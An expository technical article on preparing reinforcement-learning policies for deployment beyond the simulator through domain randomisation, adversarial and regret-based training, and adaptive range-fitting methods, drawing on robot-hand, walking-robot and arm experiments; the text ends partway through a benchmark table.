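# Domain randomisation, adversarial training and ensembles for policies that must leave the simulator

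## Policies trained in simulation and the ways deployment can differ

Domain randomisation, adversarial training and ensembles are three families of methods for preparing a policy to work outside the simulator in which it was trained. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. Engineers train policies in simulators because practice there is cheap and doesn't damage equipment. They then use the policy on a physical robot or with real people, where the floor, the sensors or the person may behave differently from the simulated version. Domain randomisation varies the simulator during training. Adversarial training searches for conditions in which the policy performs badly, and ensembles train or check the policy against several models at once. Most of these methods come from robotics, and researchers now also apply them to software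 assistants, whose environment is mostly the people they serve.

### Reinforcement learning on a walking robot

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to increase the total of later rewards. Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, used it to train a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints, to walk under joystick control. At each step the policy receives 45 numbers, including the body's angular velocity, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the angle and speed of every joint, and the joystick commands for forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. The policy outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple feedback controller converts these angles into motor torques. The reward rises as the robot follows the commands and falls with slips, tumbles and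 large torques. Each episode, or round of practice, ends after 1,000 steps or when the robot falls over.

The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of the next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must contain everything that affects what happens next, including the grip of the floor. The Go2's policy receives only part of this state. It has no camera image, and friction is not among the readings that Naik and colleagues list, so a slippery floor affects the policy's input only through how the legs and body move. A problem in which the policy receives only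 part of the state is modelled as a partially observable Markov decision process.

The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The starting state, the transitions and sometimes the policy itself are random, so the training objective is the expected return, written J(π) for a policy π.

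A policy needs a great deal of practice to improve. Naik and colleagues ran 8,192 simulated robots in parallel for a total of 250 million steps, which took about eight minutes on one consumer graphics card, plus three minutes to compile the code. A single physical robot taking 100 steps a second would need 29 days of continuous running, plus time to get up after every fall.

### Simulator parameters and the sim-to-real gap

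A simulator's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues collect these in a list ξ, which can hold masses, friction coefficients, time delays or the look of surfaces. Each setting of ξ defines its own Markov decision process, with its own transition function, and the same policy π has a different expected return J(π, ξ) in each. Naik and colleagues fixed the friction between foot and floor at 1.0 for one of their walking policies; for another, they drew it from the range 0.6 to 1.0 at the start of each episode.

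There may be no value of ξ that reproduces the real world exactly. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes between a simulator whose dynamics have the wrong parameters and one that lacks a mechanism altogether. Batteries are an example of a missing mechanism. As Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a motor's torque scales with the battery's voltage, which sags under load and with age, yet simulators rarely model batteries. No choice of friction coefficient reproduces this sag, though a policy trained with weak motors may still cope with it.

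The sim-to-real gap is the performance lost because the simulator differs from the place of deployment. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, write it as

G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π),

where ψ is one measure of performance, applied identically on both sides. That condition has practical weight. A simulated reward can use exact contact data that no physical robot possesses, so experimenters often need a second measure for the real trials; Naik and colleagues tracked seven, among them the tilt of the robot's torso. Aljalbout and colleagues keep the term "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments and use "performance gap" for the absolute difference between the two returns. The distinction is useful because one can be large while the other is small. No simulator copies the world exactly, and none has to, provided the policy tolerates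 the differences.

A policy can have a small gap between its simulated and real returns and still perform poorly. A robot that lies on the floor and does nothing gets about the same return in both settings. Users want a high real return, and the gap matters because it measures how misleading the simulated return can be.

A policy's score in simulation usually overestimates its performance in deployment. Training selects the policy that scores best in the simulator, and some of that score may come from the simulator's errors. For example, a gait that depends on unrealistically high foot friction will score well in simulation but poorly on a real floor. Muratore and colleagues call this overestimate the simulation optimisation bias. They report that it is always optimistic and that, in expectation, it shrinks as the number of different simulated domains in training grows. This result assumes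 that the deployment domain comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, which can be false if the simulators omit a real mechanism.

### Shifts in observation, in dynamics and in other agents

In an observation shift, the policy's inputs differ between simulation and deployment, which can happen even when the robot and the ground behave exactly as simulated. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained a policy for the Laikago, a four-legged robot, in a simulator that supplied the exact position and velocity of the robot's body. On the physical robot, they had to estimate both from an inertial sensor, joint encoders and force sensors in the feet. Errors from the accelerometer accumulated in the velocity estimate, and the robot drifted across the floor when the operator told it to step in place.

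In a shift of dynamics, the same state and action lead to a different next state. Lower friction, a heavier load and slow motors all cause this. Most simulators let a motor deliver its torque instantly, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, but a real motor lags behind its command. To detect such errors, *Physical AI* recommends replaying an identical sequence of commands in simulation and on the hardware and comparing the responses. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) likewise distinguishes robustness to perturbed inputs from robustness to altered dynamics.

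The third kind of shift is in the behaviour of another agent or user. A person already steers the Go2, but only with a joystick, and the policy receives just three numbers from them. When a robot shares a kitchen with someone or an assistant handles a refund, the other person's choices determine much of what happens next. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators typically represent humans as simplified agents with preset patterns of motion and basic reactions to the robot, and a policy may learn to exploit false assumptions about them. *Physical AI* does not classify people separately, and it is debatable whether they need their own category.

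Two recent papers on language-model agents place the user in different parts of the decision process. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the user's request as an observation. In tests it cites, a model had to call software tools whose fields expect English values. When the request came in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, often because the model copied Chinese words into those fields. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) puts the user in the transition function. The real user and the user simulator, a program that plays the human side, have different probability distributions over what comes next, given the conversation so far and the agent's latest reply.

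The language of an opening request affects the policy only as an unusual input. A user who rejects a bad edit that the simulated user would have praised is responding to what the policy did, and that response changes the rest of the conversation. Such responses are the reason to treat other agents separately from friction and sensor noise, even though the formalism can represent them all, as is the fact that people adapt and pursue their own purposes. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) explicitly applies the roboticists' term "sim2real gap" to simulated users.

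Wang and colleagues also bound the damage. Let δᵢ be the expected distance between the real and the simulated user's distributions at turn i, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). Let H be the number of turns and R the largest possible reward, in absolute value, at any one turn. Then, for a fixed policy,

|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ R × [ Hδ₀ + (H − 1)δ₁ + … + δ_(H−1) ].

An early error has a larger multiplier because it changes the rest of the conversation. If δ is the same at every turn, the bracket equals δH(H + 1)/2, so going from 10 turns to 20 raises the multiplier of δ from 55 to 210. The formula gives only a loose upper bound on the loss. Returns can never differ by more than 2HR, and for 20 turns the formula exceeds that limit once δ passes about 0.19, which corresponds to the two users' response distributions differing in roughly a tenth of their probability. The same algebra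 applies to other simulation errors, such as an error in friction, which also compounds over steps.

Training a policy under many different frictions does not correct a mistake in the reward. *Physical AI* gives the example of a simulator that may reward a robot for pushing a part to the right depth when the part would not hold in a real fixture.

### Four aims for training across many conditions

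When the true ξ is unknown, a designer can train one policy for a range of values. The policy has a return J(π, ξ) for each value, so the designer must decide what makes one set of returns better than another.

The simplest aim is the average return, with each condition weighted by its probability under a distribution p that the designer chooses:

maximise over π: E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p.

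Worst-case training ignores probabilities. It needs only an uncertainty set U, the set of conditions from which an adversary may choose, and it judges a policy by its lowest return there:

maximise over π: the minimum of J(π, ξ) over all ξ in U.

Between the two stands the average over the worst fraction of conditions, also called the conditional value at risk. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, describe it as a softer version of the worst-case aim. For a fraction ε,

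maximise over π: E[ J(π, ξ) | J(π, ξ) ≤ q ],

where q is the return below which a fraction ε of the conditions fall for that policy. With ε = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as ε approaches zero it approaches the worst case.

The fourth aim compares the policy with what was possible. Regret in a condition is the best return achievable there, J⋆(ξ), minus the return the policy gets there, and the aim is to

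minimise over π: the maximum of J⋆(ξ) − J(π, ξ) over all ξ in U.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Three gaits for a four-legged robot have the following returns on four equally likely floors, numbered from the grippiest (1) to the most slippery (4). Regret is how far a gait's return falls below the best of the three on the same floor.

| Gait | Floor 1 | Floor 2 | Floor 3 | Floor 4 | Average | Worst case | Worst half | Maximum regret |
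|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 95 | 80 | 5 | 70 | 5 | 42.5 | 55 |
| B | 66 | 65 | 64 | 60 | 63.75 | 60 | 62 | 34 |
| C | 74 | 72 | 72 | 55 | 68.25 | 55 | 63.5 | 26 |

A is fast and has the best average score, but it falls on the slippery floor. B has the best worst-case score. C has the best score over the worst half of the floors and the smallest maximum regret. Compared with B, C scores five points lower on floor 4 and seven or eight points higher on each of the others. The robot and the floors are the same throughout, so which policy is best depends on the aim.

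Each answer also depends on something the designer supplied. The average favours A because floor 4 has a weight of one quarter. If that weight rises to 28% and the other floors share the rest equally, C overtakes A. Without floor 4, A wins under every aim. If the set gains a floor so slick that every gait scores 0, all three worst cases drop to 0 and the worst-case aim can't be used to choose between them, but the maximum regrets don't change. Regret can, however, favour a different gait when a new one is added, even if the new one is never selected. For example, suppose a gait D scores 10 on the first three floors and 90 on the fourth. No aim selects D, but it raises the best score on floor 4, so C's maximum regret climbs to 35 and B becomes the choice with 34.

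These are old rules for deciding under ignorance. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, match uniform domain randomisation to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, the worst-case adversary to Wald's maximin rule, and their own method to Savage's minimax regret. They favour regret for tasks with a clear line between success and failure. If the difference between any success and any failure exceeds the spread of returns within either class, and some single policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimising the maximum regret selects such a policy. The three gaits meet both conditions if A's 5 on floor 4 counts as a failure and every other return as a success. The successes run from 55 to 100, a spread of 45, and the lowest is 50 above the failure. B and C succeed on every floor. Minimising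 the maximum regret selects C, while maximising the average return selects A, which fails on floor 4.

Minimax regret also does not distinguish between policies with the same largest regret. C's largest regret, 26, occurs on floor 1, so improving C on floor 4 would not change its score. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that this stalls training. Once the policy cannot lower its largest regret any further, the adversary keeps presenting the conditions that produce it, and the policy stops learning in other conditions where it could still improve.

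Domain randomisation trains a policy to maximise the average return over the distribution the designer chose. Adversarial training maximises the worst-case return within an uncertainty set or, in variants such as that of Dennis and colleagues, minimises the maximum regret. Ensembles of simulators can be used to maximise the average return or, as in *EPOpt*, the return in the worst fraction of cases. An ensemble used only to measure disagreement between its models provides a check on a policy trained for one of these objectives.

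## How domain randomisation works, and why memory matters

Domain randomisation is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the policy trains in a different simulator in each episode. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm with the following loop.

1. The engineer chooses a distribution p over the simulator parameters ξ, usually a range for each parameter.
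2. At the start of an episode, the program draws one ξ from p.
3. The current policy acts in that simulator until the episode ends, and the program stores the states, actions and rewards.
4. The learning algorithm takes a batch of stored episodes and adjusts the policy to raise its average return over them. The loop then goes back to step 2.

Each batch mixes many simulators, so each policy update follows an estimate of the gradient of the average return, E[J(π, ξ)]. If a change in behaviour gains 10 points in one simulator and loses 3 in each of four others, the average falls and training moves the policy away from that change. Engineers set the parameter ranges by judgement or fit them to measurements from the robot. The parameters need not be physical. For example, a developer can give a simulated user a new persona in each conversation.

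Peng and colleagues kept masses and friction fixed within an episode but resampled the sensor noise and the time between actions at every step. Their policy never received ξ, because it would not be available on a real robot. They gave ξ only to a second network, which estimates future returns during training and is not used after deployment.

### Randomised images

The earliest successes concerned cameras. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a compact formula for this case. Let x stand for what matters in a scene, such as an object's position, and e for what doesn't, such as its texture. A renderer turns the pair into an image o(x, e), and a network f learns to predict a label y by minimising

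E[ ℓ( f(o(x, e)), y ) ], averaged over random x and e,

where ℓ measures the error of the prediction. If y does not depend on e, this loss pushes the network to ignore e.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied this idea to locating an object on a table from a single webcam image. They made no attempt at realism. Every surface in the simulated scene had a random plain colour, a gradient between two colours or a chequered pattern. The number and position of the lights also varied, the camera moved within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box, and up to ten other objects lay on the table. On 480 real photographs of eight geometric shapes, the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. That was accurate enough for a robot to pick up the right object from a cluttered table in 38 of 40 attempts.

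Some kinds of randomisation mattered much more than others. When Tobin and colleagues left the other objects out of training, the error on real cluttered scenes rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. Keeping the camera fixed raised the error for a lone object from 1.3 cm to 2.0 cm, and removing the random image noise made almost no difference. Accuracy also fell sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 different textures.

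A network trained without randomisation can fail completely on real images. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained networks to estimate a cube's orientation from three cameras. Without randomisation, the average error was 4° in simulation and 129° on the real cube. With randomisation, it was 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on the real cube.

### Randomised dynamics

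Unlike texture, friction usually affects which action is best, so a policy can't simply learn to ignore how slippery a table is.

In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, an arm with seven joints had to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target. They randomised 95 parameters. The mass of each part of the arm varied from a quarter to four times its default, the damping of each joint from 0.2 to 20 times its default, and the puck's friction coefficient from 0.1 to 5. Training took about 100 million steps, or eight hours on a 100-core cluster. The simulator was poorly calibrated, and the joints of the real and simulated arms moved along visibly different paths when given the same commands.

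Peng and colleagues compared four policies. One used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from step to step and updates it with each new observation. The other three had no such memory, although one of them also received the last eight states and actions as input.

| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
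|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, randomised training | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight steps as input, randomised training | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Current state only, randomised training | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Current state only, no randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The benefit of randomisation is clear even with so few trials. The advantage of the LSTM is less certain, because 67% of 12 trials is 8 successes, and two or three more successes would have closed most of the gap with the LSTM.

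Peng and colleagues then retrained the LSTM policy with one parameter or group of parameters held fixed at a time. Success on the real arm fell to 25% without sensor noise and to 29% with a constant time between actions. It fell less with fixed puck friction (48%) or fixed masses for the parts of the arm (64%). Adding sensor noise and varying the time between actions mattered more for this task than varying the arm's masses, and this would be hard to guess in advance.

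### One cautious behaviour, or a memory

A policy can cope with unknown dynamics by using one behaviour that works tolerably in every simulator. It can also infer from recent experience which simulator it is in and adjust its behaviour.

An invented example shows how much the second approach can gain. A robot pushes a puck ten times and scores a point whenever it hits the target. The table is equally likely to be rough or slippery. A hard push always succeeds on the rough table and never on the slippery one, and a gentle push does the reverse. A medium push succeeds 60% of the time on both. A robot without memory does best by using a medium push every time, which averages 6 points. A robot with memory can start with a medium push, see how far the puck slides, and then choose the right push for the remaining nine. It averages 9.6 points, against 10 for a robot that knew the table from the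 start. Over 100 pushes, the three averages become 60, 99.6 and 100, so the loss without memory grows with the length of the task, while the loss with memory stays at 0.4 points.

Nobody has to program this inference. Training favours policies that infer the dynamics because they get a higher average return, provided the network can store what it infers and the parameters stay the same for long enough for the inference to be useful. In control engineering, estimating a system's parameters from its behaviour is called system identification, and a recurrent policy can learn to do it implicitly.

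### OpenAI's robot hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested both randomisation and memory on a much harder task. A five-fingered robot hand had to turn a block in its palm to a target orientation, and received a new target after each success. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, went 80 seconds without a success, or reached 50 successes.

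The simulator was a rough approximation of the real hand. It applied torque directly to the joints, whereas tendons move the real fingers, and it treated the soft fingertips as rigid. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied the block's size by 5% in either direction, friction by 30% and masses by 50%. They also added crude versions of effects the simulator left out, including slack in the motors, delayed actions, tracking markers that briefly froze, and small random forces on the block. The policy was an LSTM. To measure how much each part contributed, they trained other policies, each missing one part, and ran ten trials of each on the real hand.

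| Training condition | Mean successes | Median successes |
|---|---|---|
| All randomisations, with memory | 18.8 | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| No variation in physical parameters | 3.5 | 2 |
| No added effects (slack, delay, random forces) | 3.5 | 2 |
| No randomisation | 1.1 | 0 |
| All randomisations, policy without memory | 4.7 | 3.5 |

The first five rows are directly comparable because Andrychowicz and colleagues interleaved those trials on the same robot. They ran the memoryless policy at a different time, and the hardware can change between sessions. When Akkaya and colleagues later retested the 2018 policy on their rebuilt hand, it averaged 4.0 successes instead of 18.8. A change in equipment can therefore lower the average as much as removing memory appears to in the table.

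Two results from simulation strengthen the case for memory. Policies with and without memory learned equally fast and equally well when the simulator never varied, and the one with memory did better only under randomisation. Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that, after five seconds of handling the block, the LSTM's hidden state could be used to predict correctly in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average, even though nobody had trained the network to record its size.

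Robustness required much more training. The policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the task in a fixed simulator, and about 100 years to reach the same performance with full randomisation. On OpenAI's cluster, training took 1.5 hours and 50 hours respectively.

### Automatic domain randomisation and the Rubik's Cube

The ranges in the 2018 project took months of manual tuning. Akkaya and colleagues replaced that work with automatic domain randomisation, which widens each range as the policy succeeds.

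Every range starts as a single value, taken where possible from measurements of the real hand. At each iteration, the algorithm either generates ordinary training data from the current ranges or, with a fixed probability, tests one edge of a range. In a test, it sets a randomly chosen parameter to the lower or upper end of its range, draws the other parameters as usual, and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that edge, it averages them. If the average is above a high threshold, the edge moves outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, the edge moves inwards. Otherwise it stays where it is. The algorithm then clears the results for that edge.

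Akkaya and colleagues summarise the breadth of the d ranges by the average logarithm of their widths, which they call entropy:

(1/d) × Σᵢ log(upperᵢ − lowerᵢ).

They first compared automatic and manual ranges on the block task, using the same network and about 14 days of training for each policy. In simulation, the policy trained on manual ranges averaged 42.5 successes and the one trained on automatic ranges averaged 40.5. The simulated test used the manual ranges, which favoured the policy trained on them. On the real hand, the manual-range policy averaged only 2.7 successes, while the automatic-range policy averaged 13.3. The reported entropies imply that the automatic ranges were on average at least 1.6 times as wide as the manual ones.

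A larger run with still wider ranges reached 32.0 successes on the real hand, but it also trained for much longer, so the improvement can't be attributed to the wider ranges alone. Widening the ranges gradually helps training. Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on the final ranges from several stages of an automatic run. These policies learned more slowly than the one in the automatic run, and progress was slower when the fixed ranges were wider.

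For the Rubik's Cube, existing software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy only had to move the fingers. Akkaya and colleagues started each trial with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard as solving it. The scramble took 43 successful moves, 26 of them face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. Cameras always supplied the cube's position and orientation. In most tests, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces, but in one the cameras supplied these too. Each policy had ten trials, all with the same scramble.

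| Policy | Face angles from | Mean successful moves | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, about 2 weeks | Sensors | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, about 2 weeks | Sensors | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months of training | Sensors | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months of training, widest | Sensors | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
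| Automatic ranges, months of training, widest | Cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The hand solved a fully scrambled cube only one time in five, and never in these trials with cameras alone. The rate is low partly because the task is long. If every move were equally reliable, a 20% chance of completing 43 in a row would mean about 96% reliability per move. Across the project, the policies accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

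Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether the policy learns about its surroundings during a trial. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When they erased the policy's hidden state partway through, the next flip took longer, and then the policy sped up again. When they redrew all the physical parameters but left the hidden state alone, the flip time also jumped, and the policy dropped the cube more often than after an erasure, probably because it was still acting on outdated information. They measured flip times only in trials that reached 50 flips, because otherwise the policy would have appeared to speed up as trials in the hardest simulators ended early.

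A separate small network could predict some of the parameters from the policy's hidden state. At the start of a trial, it predicted whether a parameter was above or below average no better than chance. Within ten seconds, it was right more than 80% of the time for the cube's size, but only 50% to 60% for its mass. The policy seems to store information that helps it act, and a slightly heavier cube has little effect on how to turn a face.

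### What theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, studied how much performance a policy trained only in randomised simulators can lose in the real world. They represent the simulator as a set of candidate Markov decision processes, one for each setting of the parameters, and assume that one of them is the real world. At the start of each episode, a candidate is drawn at random and not revealed to the policy, which makes the problem a latent Markov decision process. The current state alone doesn't identify the candidate, so the best policy generally depends on the whole history of states and actions.

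Chen and colleagues define the "sim-to-real gap" as the policy's regret in the real world, not the difference between its simulated and real performance. An episode lasts H steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, so the gap can't exceed H. They assume that the numbers of states and actions are finite, and that training finds the policy with the highest possible average return when every candidate environment is equally likely.

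They also assume that mistakes are reversible, meaning that in every candidate, some policy can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. Without this condition, the gap can grow in proportion to H, which makes the guarantee useless. OpenAI's hands do not meet the condition because they cannot retrieve a block that has fallen to the floor.

Under these assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove three upper bounds. The table leaves out constant factors.

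| Candidates | Additional condition | Upper bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| M of them | Every two differ noticeably (by at least δ) in what follows some state and action | D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ |
| M of them | None | D √(M³ H log(MH)) |
| Infinitely many | Candidates close to the real world give the policy similar returns | D √(d H log(HN)) / ν + Lε |

S is the number of states. In the last row, d and N measure how complex the set of candidates is, ν is the probability of drawing a candidate within distance ε of the real world, and L is an upper bound on how fast the policy's return changes with distance.

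The first row resembles the example of the two tables. The candidates are easy to tell apart, so a policy with memory can identify the right one early, and the loss grows only with the cube of log H. In the second row, some candidates may be too similar to distinguish. The loss grows roughly with √H, so the loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. A memoryless policy has no such guarantee. Chen and colleagues also show that, for any policy, some set of M candidates causes a gap of at least a constant times √(DMH), so no method can guarantee slower growth than √H for every set of candidates.

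The central step of the proof assumes that some policy with memory, such as one that first experiments and then acts on what it has found, has a gap of at most C in every candidate. Its gaps across the M candidates then add up to at most MC. Domain randomisation finds the policy with the highest average return, which is also the policy with the smallest sum of gaps, so its gaps add up to at most MC as well. No gap is negative, so each is at most MC, including the gap in the real world.

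The policy with the best average could still have all its loss in one candidate, as gait A did on the slippery floor, and that candidate could be the real one. For an infinite set, the factor M becomes 1/ν, which grows as wider ranges make candidates close to reality rarer. If a close candidate had to match the real world to within a tenth of the range on each of ten independent parameters, ν would be about one in ten billion and the bound would be useless. But wide ranges worked well on OpenAI's hand, so the theorem does not fully explain that success.

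The theorem gives no bound if the real world lies outside the set of candidates, because the real world's gap is then not one of the terms in the sum. A weaker guarantee follows from the inequality of Wang and colleagues in the previous section. If the real world's transition probabilities differ from those of some candidate by at most δ at every step, the real world's gap is at most that candidate's gap plus δH(H + 1). Over 1,000 steps, δ = 0.001 is enough to make the extra term larger than the highest possible return.

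Experiments suggest that policies tolerate more than this worst case allows, though not reliably. Peng and colleagues taped a packet of crisps under the puck, which made it more slippery and changed how it touched the table, and the arm still succeeded in 91% of trials. Training had partly covered this change, because it randomised friction over a very wide range. Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on the robot hand, tied some of its fingers together and prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several moves each time, but they did not measure how much its performance fell. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that their robot hand could turn a ball only a few times in a row. They suspected this was because they had not randomised the parameters that control rolling, or because the ball was sensitive to small imperfections in the hand, such as screw holes, that the simulator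 lacked.

### Continuous control and explicit estimates of the dynamics

The theorems by Chen and colleagues assume a finite set of actions, which is a serious restriction because real motors accept any voltage within a range. Xu and Tran (2026) write in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* that all the bounds they know of for domain randomisation need at least a finite set of actions, and they offer no bound of their own.

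Xu and Tran tested the method on a pendulum hinged to a motorised cart. The controller must swing the pendulum upright by driving the cart back and forth. Their first controller, trained in a single noiseless simulator, flipped the motor between −10 and +10 volts in less than a twentieth of a second and broke the cart's plastic wheels within two seconds. They then smoothed the voltage with a filter, randomised the parameters to which the task was most sensitive, and gradually widened the ranges during training. The new controller swung the pendulum high enough in all their laboratory trials. The filter was essential to protect the equipment, so randomisation accounts for only part of the improvement.

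Engineers can also make a policy estimate the dynamics explicitly. Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, split the controller into two networks. A context estimator receives a set of recent transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and turns them into a short list of numbers called the context. The policy then receives this context alongside the current state. The randomised dynamics parameters are known in simulation, so the simplest way to train the estimator is to make it predict them, by minimising the squared error

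E[ ‖ĉ − c‖² ],

where c is the list of true parameters and ĉ is the estimate. Peng and colleagues had argued against such a design, because the engineer must decide in advance which parameters matter, and the real system may not fit that description.

Two other ways of training the estimator avoid the problem. In one, another network uses the context to predict the next state, and the estimator learns whatever makes that prediction accurate. In the other, the estimator learns whatever increases the policy's reward, with no target of its own. Iannotta and colleagues compared all three methods on a standard simulated control task and on a real robot arm pushing a box. Each did better than ordinary domain randomisation in every setting, but none was consistently the best.

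The ordinary policy in these experiments received only the current state. The results therefore show that recent experience is useful, as the OpenAI experiments had suggested, but they don't show that an explicit estimate works better than a recurrent policy such as an LSTM trained on the same data.

Researchers working on robot hands still use the implicit approach. *DexHOT* (2026) trains an LSTM policy in 524,288 parallel simulated environments, with random object masses, sizes and friction, random pushes on the object, and delays of up to two control steps. The hand also starts each episode at a random tilt of up to 30°. As in Peng and colleagues' work, a second network receives information during training that the policy lacks, including exact velocities and contacts.

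## Choosing what to randomise, and when randomisation helps

If the range is too narrow, it may leave out the real robot, and the guarantees of Chen and colleagues no longer apply. A range that is too wide can include tasks that no policy could solve, or make the policy so cautious that it performs poorly everywhere.

Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, found that randomising too widely can prevent a policy from learning a task. They trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer while varying the sideways position of the cabinet. The arm learned to open the drawer when the standard deviation was 2 cm, but at 10 cm it learned only to reach the handle. In another task, the arm had to swing a peg on a rope into a hole, and wide ranges produced pegs too large for the hole and ropes too short to reach it.

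The rule OpenAI used to widen randomisation ranges automatically for its robot hand keeps the task learnable, but it uses no data from the robot, so a range can grow in a direction unrelated to the real hardware. Several other methods use data from the robot to set the range.

### SimOpt, step by step

SimOpt, a method from Chebotar and colleagues, models the simulator parameters ξ with a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and alternates between training in simulation and short trials on the robot.

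1. The program trains a policy on simulators drawn from the current distribution.
2. The engineers run this policy on the real robot a few times and record observations, such as the joint angles and the position of the peg.
3. The program draws thousands of settings ξ from the current distribution and runs the same policy in each simulator.
4. It gives each setting a score D, which measures how far the simulated observations are from the real ones.
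5. It moves μ and Σ towards the settings with low scores, then returns to step 1.

If p is the current distribution, step 5 looks for a new distribution p′ that solves

minimise over p′: E[ D(τ_ξ, τ_real) ], with ξ drawn from p′, subject to KL(p′ ‖ p) ≤ ε,

where τ_ξ and τ_real are the simulated and real sequences of observations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far p′ has moved from p. The limit ε is necessary because the policy learned to act in simulators drawn from p, and its behaviour in very different ones says little about the parameters.

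D is a weighted sum of absolute and squared differences. For the peg task, Chebotar and colleagues gave each coordinate of the peg's position twenty times the weight of a joint angle. They didn't need to compute a reward on the real robot or measure the rope's stiffness.

Both tasks were tested on physical robots, with three practice runs per round. The first peg policy missed the hole, but after two rounds the arm got the peg in on 18 of 20 trials. In the drawer task, which used a different arm, the first policy pushed too hard on the handle with one finger, which forced the gripper open. After one round, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 trials. The peg task therefore needed six practice runs on the robot and the drawer task three, although the simulated training used a cluster of 64 graphics processors.

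Chebotar and colleagues compared SimOpt with wide, fixed ranges only in simulation, not on either robot. They moved the simulated cabinet 15 cm or 22 cm from its expected place. SimOpt found the new position after three rounds at 15 cm and five at 22 cm, while a fixed range wide enough to include it had produced no working policy.

The fitted values needn't be physically correct. In the peg task, the compliance and damping of the robot's joints became correlated in Σ, because an error in one can compensate for an error in the other. The simulator can then reproduce the recorded motion with both values wrong, but it may fail to predict a different motion.

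### BayRn, DROPO and a benchmark

BayRn, short for Bayesian domain randomisation, scores a set of ranges by the return that the resulting policy gets on the real robot. After each trial, it updates a statistical model of how the return depends on the ranges, and uses the model to choose the next ranges to try. The simulated motion doesn't have to match the real motion, but every trial requires a newly trained policy and a way to measure the reward on the hardware.

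DROPO works from a fixed set of recordings, which can come from an older policy or from a person guiding the robot. For each recorded step, it puts the simulator into the recorded state, applies the recorded action and compares the simulated next state with the real one. It then chooses the parameter means and variances that make the recorded next states most probable. The method requires a complete record of the state. Chebotar and colleagues could not have used it for the peg, because they had no way to track how the rope was bent.

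*Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues, 2023) compared these three methods with DROID, which replays a whole recorded sequence of actions in the simulator without correcting the state during the replay. The benchmark used a second simulator with hidden parameters in place of a real robot. The simulated bodies ranged from a one-legged hopper with 4 unknown parameters to a humanoid with 30. Each method received at most five recordings of 200 steps, about ten seconds of movement in total.

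Tiboni and colleagues ran three versions of each task. In the first, the simulator could match the target exactly. In the second, they added sensor noise. In the third, they fixed some parameters at 20% below their true values and left them out of the fit.

| Method | What it needs from the robot | Results in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
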